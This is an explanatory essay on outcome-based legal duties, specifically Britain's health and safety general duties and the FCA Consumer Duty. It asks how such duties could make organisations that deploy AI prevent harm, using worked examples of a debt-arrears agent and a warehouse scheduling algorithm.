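# Outcome-based legal duties as a model for making AI deployers prevent harm

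## What an outcome-based duty is and who would owe it

An outcome-based duty is a legal duty that requires an organisation to secure a result but lets it choose how. British law has two large examples. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and the Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) brought into force in 2023, requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Both are general duties, meaning that they cover a whole activity, not only listed hazards. A lawmaker could similarly require organisations that use AI to prevent harm from their systems, without prescribing the method.

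To illustrate the choices, suppose a lender uses an AI agent to talk to customers who have fallen behind on their loans, or are "in arrears". The agent is software built on a language model, and it can agree a repayment plan with a customer without staff approval. A supplier built the agent, using a model that a different company trained. The agent holds 200,000 conversations a year, so a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand reaches 200 people annually, most of them already short of money.

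### One instruction in three forms

Suppose a lawmaker wants to keep customers in arrears out of repayment plans they cannot afford. An outcome-based duty might require the lender to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A breach requires showing that customers came to harm (or, under some wordings, faced a risk of it), that the lender's conduct contributed, and that a reasonable lender would have foreseen the harm and done more to prevent it. Legal regimes differ on which side must prove the last point. Much of the evidence will be expert opinion, comparison with other lenders, and the lender's records of what it knew.

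A process duty would instead require the lender to follow a procedure. The lender might have to assess, before launch and every six months afterwards, how the agent could agree to plans that customers can't afford, and then act on the findings. The regulator could prove a breach without finding an injured customer, by showing that the assessment is missing, late or too thin. A lender that followed the procedure properly has complied even if customers are harmed.

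Under a prescriptive rule, the lawmaker specifies what the agent must do, such as ask about income and essential spending before it proposes a payment. A single transcript in which the agent proposes a payment without asking proves a breach.

Suppose a customer types in a monthly wage when the agent has asked for a weekly one. The agent accepts the figure and agrees to £400 a month, and the customer stops heating the flat. The lender has complied with the prescriptive rule because the agent asked the required question. Whether it has met the process duty depends on whether a decent assessment would have covered mistaken figures. Under the outcome-based duty, the question is whether a reasonable lender would have expected some customers to mistype and checked the answer against its own records, which it probably would have.

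### Coglianese's classification

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts legal commands by whether they require a means (an action) or an end (a result), and by whether they target one contributor to the problem or the problem itself, which he calls "micro" and "macro". The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) adapted the scheme for safety regulation in high-hazard industries. Each cell below pairs one of the framework's examples with a version for the arrears agent.

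| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Prescriptive rule: install a particular type of valve. *The agent must ask about income.* | Performance standard: limit sulphur dioxide emissions to certain levels. *No more than one plan in 1,000 may exceed the customer's spare income.* |
| **Macro** | Management-based rule: set up and run a safety management programme. *The lender must assess and control the risk of unaffordable plans.* | General duty: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. *The lender must avoid foreseeable harm to customers in arrears.* |

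The everyday labels can mislead. The National Academies point out that some professionals use "performance-based" to mean an emissions limit and others to mean a management programme, so it is safer to look at what the command requires than at what people call it.

General duties, like liability for accidents, sit in the macro-ends cell. They work when people anticipate the consequences of causing harm. Maintenance staff, for example, put out wet-floor signs without a rule requiring them, because somebody might slip and the building's owner might have to pay. This mechanism fails when a firm believes the accident will not happen, when insurance or bankruptcy limits its potential losses, or when the profit from misconduct exceeds the penalty. Coglianese (2024), in *Rule Design*, therefore describes general duties as typically a backstop to rules of other designs. A general duty used as the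 main instrument for regulating AI would have a larger role than that.

The grid oversimplifies when macro-ends rules apply. He describes them as applying after an incident, but the general duty in American workplace law covers recognised hazards that are "likely to cause" death or serious injury as well as those already causing it. Under that wording, an employer can be in breach before anyone is hurt. A general duty for AI could apply only after harm occurs or also before it, and the difference matters a great deal if the harm is severe.

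*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), co-written by the scheme's author, argues for management-based regulation of AI rather than outcome-based duties, on the ground that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for fixed limits. A ban on using race as an input, for example, does not end discrimination if the model finds the same pattern in zip codes. The paper makes an exception for narrow tasks such as braking, where a car's braking system can still face an ordinary test whether or not it contains AI.

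Their objection counts against both micro cells. It doesn't count against general duties, which don't prescribe a path either. The choice between the two macro designs depends on whether anyone can observe the outcome. Coglianese recommends management-based rules where results are hard to measure, but concedes that firms may treat the required planning as "window dressing". The lender can count missed payments, broken plans and complaints, so a duty about results is workable there. Such a duty is much less workable for a system whose worst failure would happen once. The National Academies warn that where harm could be catastrophic, penalties after the event can be unacceptable as the only control.

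### What rules and standards cost

A second body of theory concerns money and timing. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal commands by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts. A court or regulator settles the content of a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", when it judges what somebody did. Rules therefore usually cost more to create. Standards cost more to use, because each person deciding how to act, and each tribunal, has to work out what the words require.

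Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends on how often people have to interpret the standard. If *D* is the extra cost of writing the rule and *d* is the extra cost each time someone interprets the standard, the rule is cheaper once the number of interpretations, *N*, passes *D*/*d*. In a hypothetical case where the rule costs £450,000 more to write and each interpretation of the standard costs £3,000 more, the rule becomes cheaper after 150 interpretations. Fifty lenders that each take advice once a year would reach that number in three years. If a new generation of AI agents made the rule obsolete after two years, the standard would have cost less.

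*N* is easy to misjudge. The lender decides once how to set up the agent, and the agent repeats that decision across 200,000 conversations, so these do not count as 200,000 legal judgements. *N* rises only when conversations raise questions that nobody considered.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a command when they can cheaply find out how it applies to them, so a vague duty leads to some lost compliance as well as lawyers' fees. He also distinguishes when a law's content is set, before or after people act, from how detailed it is. A rule can be intricate and a court can apply a standard crudely, so the usual complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct is often a complaint about rules with too little detail.

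The choice need not be permanent. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat specificity as a spectrum. For developers of the most capable AI systems, they recommend starting mostly with high-level principles under close oversight, then moving towards rules over time. One of their stated assumptions is that these developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. That is plausible for a handful of rich AI companies, but much less so for the organisations that use AI, which include small lenders. Coglianese observes that some regulated firms, often because of their size, need to be told exactly what to do.

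### Reasonable care, and no guarantee

Most duties called "outcome-based" limit how much someone must do to achieve the outcome. Under section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, for example, an employer must "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable", the health, safety and welfare of its employees. In practice, the employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

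The FCA's rule that a firm "must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers" is less absolute than it looks. The test is what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm carrying on the same activity with the same product, and the FCA's guidance describes the Consumer Duty as "underpinned by the concept of reasonableness". The rules do not define foreseeable harm, as the law firm Browne Jacobson notes in its commentary on the Duty.

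The "ends" label in Coglianese's grid is slightly misleading for both British duties, because a bad result starts an inquiry that is largely about conduct. A lender can therefore comply with its duty even if it fails to protect a customer. A guarantee of the outcome would look more like strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

### Regulatory duties and negligence

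Reasonable care is also the test in negligence, the part of private law that lets people claim compensation from those who carelessly injured them. The two kinds of duty can apply to the same event. Bectu's *Health and safety law*, a guide from a British trade union, describes the standard case, in which the state may prosecute an employer after a workplace injury and the injured worker may separately sue for negligence. The prosecution is meant to punish the employer rather than compensate the worker.

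Legislators decide whether a breach of the regulatory duty also gives victims a claim. Section 47 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 rules this out for the general duties but preserves any claim that exists independently of the Act. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, by contrast, a private person who loses money through a breach of an FCA rule can normally sue unless the rules remove that right. The FCA removed it for the Consumer Duty. Its *A new Consumer Duty* (2022) records a polarised consultation, in which consumer groups argued that the threat of lawsuits would make firms comply and industry replied that the Financial Ombudsman Service was a better route to redress. The FCA sided with industry "at this time", to let firms adapt without the threat of private action, and kept its power to require restitution.

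For the arrears agent, the regulatory route probably matters more. If the agent wrongly adds £60 to the debts of 200 customers, hardly any of them will go to court, but a regulator can treat all 200 errors as one failure. Negligence is also strongest for injury to people and damage to property, and an unaffordable repayment plan is neither. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists further weaknesses in American law. Victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular system, most viable claims settle before they set a precedent, and a final judgment can take years or decades. The paper still supports keeping negligence alongside regulation, because courts can judge a new technology case by case without waiting for a regulator to update its requirements.

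### Deployers, developers and the chain between them

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activities or offers it to others under its own authority. A developer builds and trains an AI model or system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls a developer a "provider". The lender is the deployer, the model company developed the model, and the supplier developed the agent that runs on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls a firm like the lender the "user" and a firm like the supplier the "deployer", but its account of what each party knows still applies.

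The model company knows its model's limitations but has little idea that anyone is collecting debts with it. The supplier adapts the model to the task, often with less technical capacity than the model company has. The lender understands its customers and what happens to them when a conversation goes wrong, but may never hear about weaknesses the other two discovered. Sometimes firms withhold this information for commercial reasons, and sometimes the firm further up the chain has not noticed the risk itself. Other risks appear only when parts of the system are combined. A model inclined to agree with people may be harmless on its own, and so may an instruction to end each conversation with a plan, but when the supplier puts them together, a desperate customer may offer to pay too much.

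Reed and colleagues conclude that placing every obligation on one party makes it answerable for things it does not know about or control. They would still hold the regulated firm primarily responsible, but would give the other parties obligations in proportion to what they contribute, know and can prevent. Financial regulation already does the first of these. The FCA holds authorised firms responsible for their regulatory obligations even when they outsource the work, and expects them to arrange for suppliers to provide the data needed to monitor customers' outcomes.

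It is reasonable to start with the deployer. The lender decided to use an agent, chose its goal, receives the complaints and can switch the agent off. It can also refuse to buy from a supplier that will not disclose test results. Its leverage depends on its size, and a small lender has very little over a model company with which it has no contract.

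## How Britain's health and safety duty works

Britain regulated safety at work mainly through detailed rules for more than a century, and the general duties of 1974 were a reaction against them. In May 1970, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work and half a million were being injured, the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the state-owned National Coal Board, to review the whole field. Parliament enacted the design proposed in the committee's 1972 report, *Safety and Health at Work*, usually called the Robens Report, two years after it was published.

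### What the Robens committee found wrong

The committee's first complaint was that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes had nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. In England, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared enforcement with local authorities, yet about five million people, in places such as schools, hospitals and airports, worked outside the system. Regulations from 1903 on cutting files by hand were still in force. New regulations took five years on average to go from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen.

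The committee cited a 1969 explosion at Dudgeons Wharf in London as an example. A factory inspector had visited disused oil tanks due for demolition, could not tell whether factory law or construction law applied, and referred the question to a superior. It was still unsettled two weeks later, when the explosion happened. The committee objected that officials had to work out which statute applied when they needed to know who understood the danger, though it did not blame the delay for the explosion.

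Its second complaint was that the rules mostly dealt with physical conditions, such as machine guards and lighting, while most accidents came from lifting, falling and misusing hand tools. In 1966, inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months and counted 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 involved a clear breach of regulations. The inspectors thought extra regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. The survey is good evidence that the existing rules missed most accidents, but it doesn't show that a general duty would have prevented them. Anyone making the same argument about AI would need to count how many harmful incidents involved a breach of existing rules.

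After new rules on power presses in 1965, accidents at the machines fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee accepted these figures as strong evidence that detailed regulations can work in some circumstances.

The Robens committee's most disputed finding was that "apathy" was the main cause of accidents, and that a mass of externally imposed rules encouraged it. Some readers thought this blamed the victims. Ashton (2022) disagrees in *Reflections on Robens*, pointing out that the committee placed responsibility on those who create risks as well as those who work with them, and told employers to look first at their own attitudes.

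The committee proposed a single Act that would open with a plain statement of the basic duties, and a single authority to administer it. Regulations would state objectives where possible, and codes of practice, which are easier to revise, would supply most of the detail. Some lawyers objected that a general duty would only restate what the common law already required. The committee replied that few laypeople knew the common law, and that inspectors needed a mandate to look at a whole workplace, not just the items covered by specific regulations.

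The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, had told the committee that safety would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. The Act never limited inspectors in this way, because detailed regulations continued alongside the duties. Britain's experience since 1974 therefore can't show how general duties would work without detailed rules to back them.

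### Who owes what to whom

Three sections of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* matter most for AI.

| Section | Who owes the duty | Whom it protects | What they must secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | Employers | Their employees | Health, safety and welfare at work |
| **3** | Employers and some self-employed people | Others whom the business may affect | No exposure to risks to health or safety |
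| **6** | Designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers | People at work who use the equipment | Equipment that is safe by design, with adequate testing and information |

The words "so far as is reasonably practicable" limit the main duty in each section. Section 2 lists parts of the employer's duty, such as training, supervision, safe premises and safe "systems of work". A system of work is the way a job is organised, including who does what, in what order and how fast. Section 3 covers contractors, visitors and passers-by.

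Section 6 is the part most relevant to the AI supply chain. A supplier must arrange any testing needed to show that the equipment is safe, and tell the customer what use it was designed or tested for. If the supplier later learns of a serious risk, it must take reasonably practicable steps to send revised information. Manufacturers must also do research to find and reduce risks. These duties cover only matters within each party's control. A supplier can hand over part of its responsibility if the customer promises in writing to take specified safety steps, but an importer cannot excuse itself by saying that a foreign designer controlled the design.

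A similar duty to pass on new information would help the lender in the arrears example, which may never hear about weaknesses its supplier has found. Section 6 itself probably would not help, because it covers "articles" and substances for use at work, and the Act defines an article as plant or a component of plant. Software that controls a robot arm fits that definition easily, but it is doubtful whether software sold on its own does.

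### What "reasonably practicable" means

The Act does not define the phrase, and the usual definition comes from an older mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure (CASCAIDr's summary of the case, 2017). The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

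Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and is excused if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this. The judgment also requires the owner to do the weighing before the accident (Bampton, 2025), so an unlikely accident still counts as unlikely after it has happened.

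The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's main workplace safety regulator, built its approach on this passage. HSE's guide for new staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*, uses the abbreviation for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as equivalent to the legal phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". The guide presumes that the employer will adopt a safeguard, and the employer has to justify leaving it out. It gives the example that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

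Most decisions are made without such arithmetic. Inspectors normally compare the employer's precautions with good practice that HSE has recognised after discussion with industry, unions and others. An employer may do something different if it can show that this works at least as well. A stricter standard does not become compulsory for everyone just because a few firms adopt it. If a technology is too new to have established good practice, as is likely for many uses of AI, the employer should follow whatever existing practice fits and then weigh each further precaution from first principles.

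### Levels of tolerable risk

HSE also sets rough limits on how much risk is tolerable at all. These limits began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose inspector recommended that HSE publish guidelines. HSE (1988) did so, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other industries.

An annual risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 is normally intolerable for a worker, whatever the benefits of the work. The limit is about 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. A risk below about 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable if the dutyholder has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The levels are guidelines, and the legal duty still applies to a risk below 1 in a million if a cheap precaution would reduce it further.

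### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard would protect 500 workers for ten years, cutting each one's annual risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. The number of deaths it should prevent is:

500 × (1/10,000 − 1/50,000) × 10 = 0.4

In November 2026, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* put the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. About three-quarters of that represents the loss of life itself, and the rest is financial, including lost output. The benefit of the safeguard is therefore about £906,000. (Rounding the value to £2 million per death gives £800,000.)

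If the safeguard costs £1.5 million, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. The test of gross disproportion works differently. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view circulated among pipeline operators, gives it as a formula. An employer can leave out a safeguard if

cost ÷ benefit > *DF*

where *DF*, the "disproportion factor", is some number above one. If *DF* is three, the employer must spend up to £2.72 million. The £1.5 million safeguard costs only 1.7 times its benefit, so the law still requires it.

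The factor of three is a judgement, and with a factor of 1.5 the employer in the example could refuse the safeguard. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE traces the figure to the regulator's submission to the Sizewell inquiry, which proposed a factor of up to three for workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. HSE calls these rules of thumb and has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross. It adds that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which considerations count.

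The other inputs can matter just as much:

| Assumption | Benefit | Three times the benefit | Is the £1.5 million safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £906,000 | £2.72 million | Yes |
| Future benefits discounted at 1.5% a year | £848,000 | £2.54 million | Yes |
| Starting risk is 1 in 20,000, not 1 in 10,000 | £340,000 | £1.02 million | No |
| Safeguard also prevents two serious injuries a year | £1.82 million | £5.45 million | Yes, even with a factor of one |

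The discount rate is the effective rate that HSE gives for safety benefits. Each serious injury in the last row is valued at £45,600, which is HSE's figure for an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a week. Discounting barely changes the answer, but halving the starting risk reverses it. A starting risk of 1 in 10,000 is hard to measure at a single site, since a workforce of 500 would average one death every 20 years. An employer that wants to avoid the expense could easily assume a lower risk, which is why HSE expects dutyholders to test their assumptions. HSE also says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument for leaving out a safeguard, or a reason to fall below established good practice.

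### Risk without injury

An employer can break the law without anyone being hurt. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum had failed to maintain the cooling towers of its air-conditioning system properly, which created a risk that legionella bacteria would escape into the street. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, or even that the bacteria had reached the air outside, because section 3 forbids exposing people to risks, and a risk is a possibility of danger. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords excluded trivial or fanciful risks from the duty.

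This partly answers the worry that general duties take effect only after harm is done. A regulator can act on a badly maintained cooling tower before anyone falls ill, if it finds out about the tower.

Sections 2 and 3 don't mention foreseeability, but it still matters indirectly. In *R v HTM* (2006), two employees of HTM, a roadworks subcontractor, died when the lighting tower they were moving, which extended to 9.1 metres, touched power lines 7.5 metres above the ground. HTM wanted to argue that it had trained them properly and could not have foreseen what they did. The prosecution replied that foreseeability was irrelevant to these offences. The Court of Appeal allowed HTM's evidence because an employer weighs the likelihood of an accident when deciding which precautions are reasonably practicable.

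Foreseeability is therefore a way to estimate the risk in Asquith's balancing test, and an employer cannot avoid liability just by saying it did not foresee the accident. If a cheap precaution against a known type of danger was available, it matters little whether the employer could have foreseen the exact sequence of events. Section 6 gives suppliers more protection because it disregards any risk shown to arise in circumstances that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

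### Critics of the cost-benefit reading

HSE's reading of the law is open to challenge. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the British safety trade magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim that predates the 1974 Act, whereas breaches of the general duties are crimes. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, a law firm's commentary (Nail, 2025), recounts that the UK's highest court examined the test in 2011 in *Baker v Quantum*. A judgment in that case described gross disproportion as an "unjustified gloss" on the legislation. However, *Baker* has the same weakness as *Edwards*, because it was also a civil claim under an older statute, the Factories Act 1961.

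If the law requires a safeguard only when its cost is in ordinary proportion to the risk, the employer in the worked example could probably refuse to spend £1.5 million for a benefit of £906,000. The dispute does not affect precautions that cost less than they save, or those that cost ten times what they save.

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a government taskforce's report, recommended replacing the gross disproportion test. Nail considers this recommendation important for health and safety regulation well beyond the nuclear industry. In March 2026, ministers responded by promising an expert panel on how regulators and the nuclear industry interpret tolerable risk (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026). The UK government has promised to carry out its whole response by the end of 2027, subject to legislative timelines.

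Engineers have a more practical complaint. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* summarises a discussion in which participants said that people increasingly understand the test as "as low as the regulator will permit". A firm that cannot tell when it has done enough may rationally do too much, and its freedom to choose its own methods is then worth less than it appears. Participants wanted more consistent interpretation so that firms could push back, but they did not argue for less regulation.

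Trade unionists, by contrast, object that the qualification is too lenient. ETUI-REHS, a research institute of the European trade union movement, contrasts HTM's acquittal with European law, under which an employer must ensure safety in every aspect of the work. The European Commission took the United Kingdom to the EU's Court of Justice over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", and lost in 2007. The union objection is still reasonable as a matter of policy, since under the British test two workers can die without anyone having broken the duty.

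The money values are also in doubt. HSE brought together a group of government bodies concerned about the robustness of the figure for a year of life, and the resulting study considered whether new research could replace it. Better values would help, but in the example the result depends more on the estimate of the starting risk. Together, the criticisms suggest that the calculation is better for exposing an employer's assumptions than for settling close cases, because its result is too easy to steer.

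### HSE's approach to AI

HSE holds that the 1974 Act already covers AI at work, because the Act sets objectives whatever the technology. In the current statement of its approach, HSE says the law requires a risk assessment for uses of AI that affect workplace health and safety, followed by controls that reduce the risks so far as is reasonably practicable. These risks include cyber security threats. HSE also oversees AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery. Its stated aim is for AI risk to stop being "novel" and for employers to manage it like any other risk.

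In the version published in September 2025, HSE said only that it "expects" a risk assessment, and listed principles from the government's AI white paper, including transparency and accountability. In the current version, HSE drops the list and promises new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. It is also studying how leaving some of their thinking to a machine affects people's performance in high-hazard industries.

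Employers know that the duty applies to AI, but until the guidance and technical benchmarks arrive, they have little recognised good practice to copy. The general duty has avoided the delay that troubled the Robens committee, but it leaves each employer to work out the details.

### A warehouse scheduling algorithm

Suppose a warehouse buys software that sets the shifts, breaks and hourly targets of 300 pickers, who collect goods from the shelves. To meet delivery deadlines, the software raises the targets and spreads breaks unevenly. Some pickers develop back and shoulder problems, and others start cutting through forklift aisles.

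The warehouse owes its employees a safe system of work under section 2, and a schedule that controls the pace of the job is very likely part of that system. It owes agency workers and visiting drivers at least the duty in section 3. Whether the supplier owes a duty under section 6 is less certain, for the reason already given about software. New South Wales has reduced this kind of doubt by amending its safety law to cover such software expressly.

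An inspector could act before a forklift hit anyone because, as in the Science Museum case, the breach would be exposing people to the risk. Records of targets, routes and near misses could help prove it. The warehouse might say that it had told pickers to stay out of the forklift aisles, much as HTM relied on its training. That argument would be weak if pickers could meet their targets only by taking the short cut, because an employer can easily foresee that people will try to meet the targets it sets.

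The warehouse then weighs the cost of a measure against its benefit. Suppose a cap on hourly targets would prevent three cases of long-term back or shoulder pain a year, at a cost of £350,000 in lost output. HSE values a case of ill health that keeps someone off work for at least a week at £51,100, so the benefit is £153,300 and the cost is 2.3 times as large. That is below a disproportion factor of three, so the warehouse must introduce the cap.

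Suppose the warehouse could instead rotate pickers between tasks for £40,000 a year and prevent two of the three cases. Rotation is plainly required, since it costs less than it saves. Once rotation is in place, the cap would prevent only one further case and would cost nearly seven times the benefit, so the warehouse could refuse it. The order in which an employer considers its options can therefore change what the law requires, so an inspector should ask which alternatives the employer looked at and whether rotation works as well as claimed.

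The warehouse also needs to check the software after installation. An update may change how it balances speed against rest, and a system that learns from past shifts may start to shorten breaks because that raises output. The warehouse can compare injury reports and actual breaks before and after each change, keep a supervisor who can override the schedule, and refuse unexplained updates. These steps cost little compared with the harm they are meant to prevent, so it would be hard to reject them as grossly disproportionate.

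The duty protects only health, safety and welfare at work. If the algorithm cuts a picker's hours until they can't pay the rent, the loss of income falls outside section 2, just as the arrears customer's unaffordable debt would fall outside section 3.

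## How the Consumer Duty works

The Consumer Duty, which has applied to British financial firms since July 2023, covers unaffordable repayment plans. It protects retail customers, including people who have only applied for a product and, in some markets, very small businesses and charities. In consumer lending it covers all regulated credit activities, so it protects the lender's customers in the arrears example. It does not cover unregulated business lending.

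### From fair treatment to good outcomes

In the 2000s, the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, ran a programme called Treating Customers Fairly. The programme described outcomes that customers should see, but the underlying legal obligation was Principle 6 of the regulator's rulebook, which required firms to pay due regard to their customers' interests and treat them fairly. Principle 7 also required firms to communicate clearly and without misleading anyone. A firm could arguably meet both by explaining a poor product accurately and selling it to everyone on the same terms.

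PFS's *Good Practice Guide* (2022), written for financial advisers, lists the aims of the Consumer Duty, which included preventing harm, letting the FCA act against firms that exploited gaps in existing rules, and getting firms to ask whether something was right rather than whether it was "within the regulations". According to the FCA, Parliament also required it, through the Financial Services Act 2021, to consult on a duty of care, and the Consumer Duty was the result. Where the Duty applies, it replaces Principles 6 and 7.

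### Principle 12 and the three cross-cutting rules

The Duty's top-level requirement is Principle 12, which says a firm must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". This wording is broad. *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, the chapter of the FCA's rulebook that contains the detail, narrows it with three rules, called cross-cutting because they apply to everything a firm does for retail customers. These rules "exhaust" what Principle 12 requires, so a firm cannot breach the Principle without breaching one of them.

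The first rule is to act in good faith, which means being honest, dealing fairly and openly, and behaving as customers reasonably expect. A firm can break this rule by doing the same task faster when it benefits than when the customer does. If the arrears agent confirms a higher payment in seconds but takes three days over a request for a lower one, the lender needs an objective reason for the difference. The rule also requires a firm that finds it has caused customers foreseeable harm to put things right, with compensation where appropriate.

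The second rule requires a firm to avoid causing foreseeable harm, whether by acting or failing to act. The lender might breach it when the agent agrees to £400 a month, or when the lender leaves the plan in place after the customer writes that they have stopped heating the flat.

The third rule requires firms to enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. A firm can usually assume that the customer wants to use the product and get its full benefit. If it learns of a more specific objective, such as a borrower's wish to clear the arrears before going on parental leave, it should consider how to help.

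### The four outcomes

Below the cross-cutting rules are more detailed rules on four "outcomes".

| Outcome | What the rules require | What they could mean for the arrears agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Products and services** | Design and test a product or service for a defined group of customers | Test the agent on people with irregular incomes or poor mental health, as well as on typical borrowers |
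| **Price and value** | Charge an amount that is reasonable for the benefits | Include arrears fees when assessing the loan's value |
| **Consumer understanding** | Help customers to make timely, informed decisions | Show the length and total cost of a plan, then check that the customer has understood |
| **Consumer support** | Meet customers' needs without unreasonable barriers | Let customers reach a person, and make a plan as easy to change as to accept |

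Several of these rules are process duties. A manufacturer, the FCA's term for a firm that designs or runs a product, must have an approval process and carry out a value assessment. A few rules are stricter. For example, a manufacturer must not launch a new product if tests show that it does not meet the needs of its intended customers. The Consumer Duty is therefore a general duty that includes process duties and some prescriptive rules.

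This mixture means the FCA could treat the launch of an untested agent as a breach before any customer lost money, if the agent counts as a product or a significant change to one. The agent probably does, because the rules define products to include services, but a lender could dispute that.

The rules on consumer support apply most directly to automated services. The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) criticises an automated telephone system that handles a few common queries and gives callers no option for anything else. It also criticises digital tools that some firms used to arrange help for borrowers during the pandemic. Some customers had to register on more than one system, and others waited a day or more to hear whether their payment plan was confirmed. The FCA thinks a firm that offers support mainly through one channel will probably need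 a live human service for some unusual or sensitive problems. A firm would find it hard to defend an automated arrears agent that could never transfer a customer to staff.

Speed can also count against a firm. The support rules require "appropriate friction", a pause or extra step that gives the customer time to think. An agent that could get a customer to agree to a two-year plan in 90 seconds may first need to show them how much they would have left to live on each month.

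A lender could satisfy every detailed rule under the four outcomes and still breach the cross-cutting duty to avoid foreseeable harm, because the outcomes help to define the cross-cutting rules but do not cover everything those rules require.

### What a firm should foresee

Harm is foreseeable if a prudent firm, acting reasonably, could have predicted or expected the harmful result. Under the FCA's guidance, the test is what the firm knew, or could reasonably have known, at the time. That depends partly on what information the firm collects, which depends on its size and services. But every firm must collect enough information to avoid foreseeable harm, so the lender could not protect itself by choosing not to keep transcripts.

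Harm can also become foreseeable over time. Suppose the agent treats "I'll manage somehow" as agreement to a payment. Perhaps nobody would have expected that at launch, but after twenty complaints the lender should expect more, and it must act because it has a continuing relationship with its borrowers. A firm that dealt with a customer only once, such as a broker who arranged the loan, does not have to act on harm that becomes foreseeable later.

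A prudent firm is expected to do more when its customers face greater danger. The FCA identifies falling into arrears as a time when customers are particularly exposed to harm and a firm may need to do more. It adds that one reasonable solution is not enough. The firm should also ask whether that solution works for all the customers affected and, if it doesn't, what would help the rest.

### Risks the customer accepted

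A firm does not have to protect customers from a risk inherent in the product if it reasonably believes that they understood and accepted that risk. For example, a mortgage carries the risk of repossession, and most investments carry the risk of a fall in the market. Whether the belief is reasonable depends on how well the firm designed and explained the product.

The exception covers the ordinary consequences of debt much better than it covers the agent's mistakes. The borrowers in the example may have accepted that missed payments would bring charges and damage their credit records, but they did not accept that software might misread their income.

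A harder case is the customer who sees the figures, understands that £400 is too much, and insists on paying it anyway because they are ashamed of the debt. Under the guidance, a firm need not stop an "insistent customer" from making a poor decision, but should take steps to ensure the customer understands the risks. Someone in distress may insist for reasons a prudent lender ought to notice, and the guidance doesn't specify how hard the lender must look for them.

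### Responsibility along the chain

The Duty applies to any authorised firm that can determine or "materially influence" what happens to retail customers, even if they are not its clients. Each firm's share of responsibility depends on its actual role, regardless of the contracts. Firms do not normally have to police one another, but a firm that finds another firm in the chain causing harm must raise it with those concerned. It must also tell the FCA if it becomes aware that the other firm may be breaking the Duty.

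This works reasonably well for a fund manager, an investment platform and a financial adviser, all of which the FCA regulates. It works less well for AI because the Duty binds only firms the FCA regulates, and these usually don't include software suppliers. Even for regulated firms, the guidance says that a role limited to "providing IT systems" is not a material influence. A supplier that chose how hard the agent should press for payment would have much more influence than that phrase suggests, but if unregulated it would still have no obligations under the Duty.

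The lender therefore carries the whole obligation. Under the FCA's guidance, a firm may use a third party's tool to meet its own obligations only if it is satisfied that the outputs are appropriate and fit for purpose. Health and safety law divides the burden, since section 6 of the 1974 Act puts duties directly on those who design and supply equipment for work. The FCA's approach gives customers one clear party to hold responsible, but that party must vouch for a system it may not be able to inspect.

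### One bad result and a pattern of them

Principle 12 requires a firm to *act* to deliver good outcomes, and the guidance accepts that individual customers will sometimes get poor ones. A customer may lose their job the day after agreeing a sensible plan, or a call centre may face an unpredictable surge in demand. When support fails one person, the FCA expects the firm to deal with the failure promptly and fairly, with redress where appropriate.

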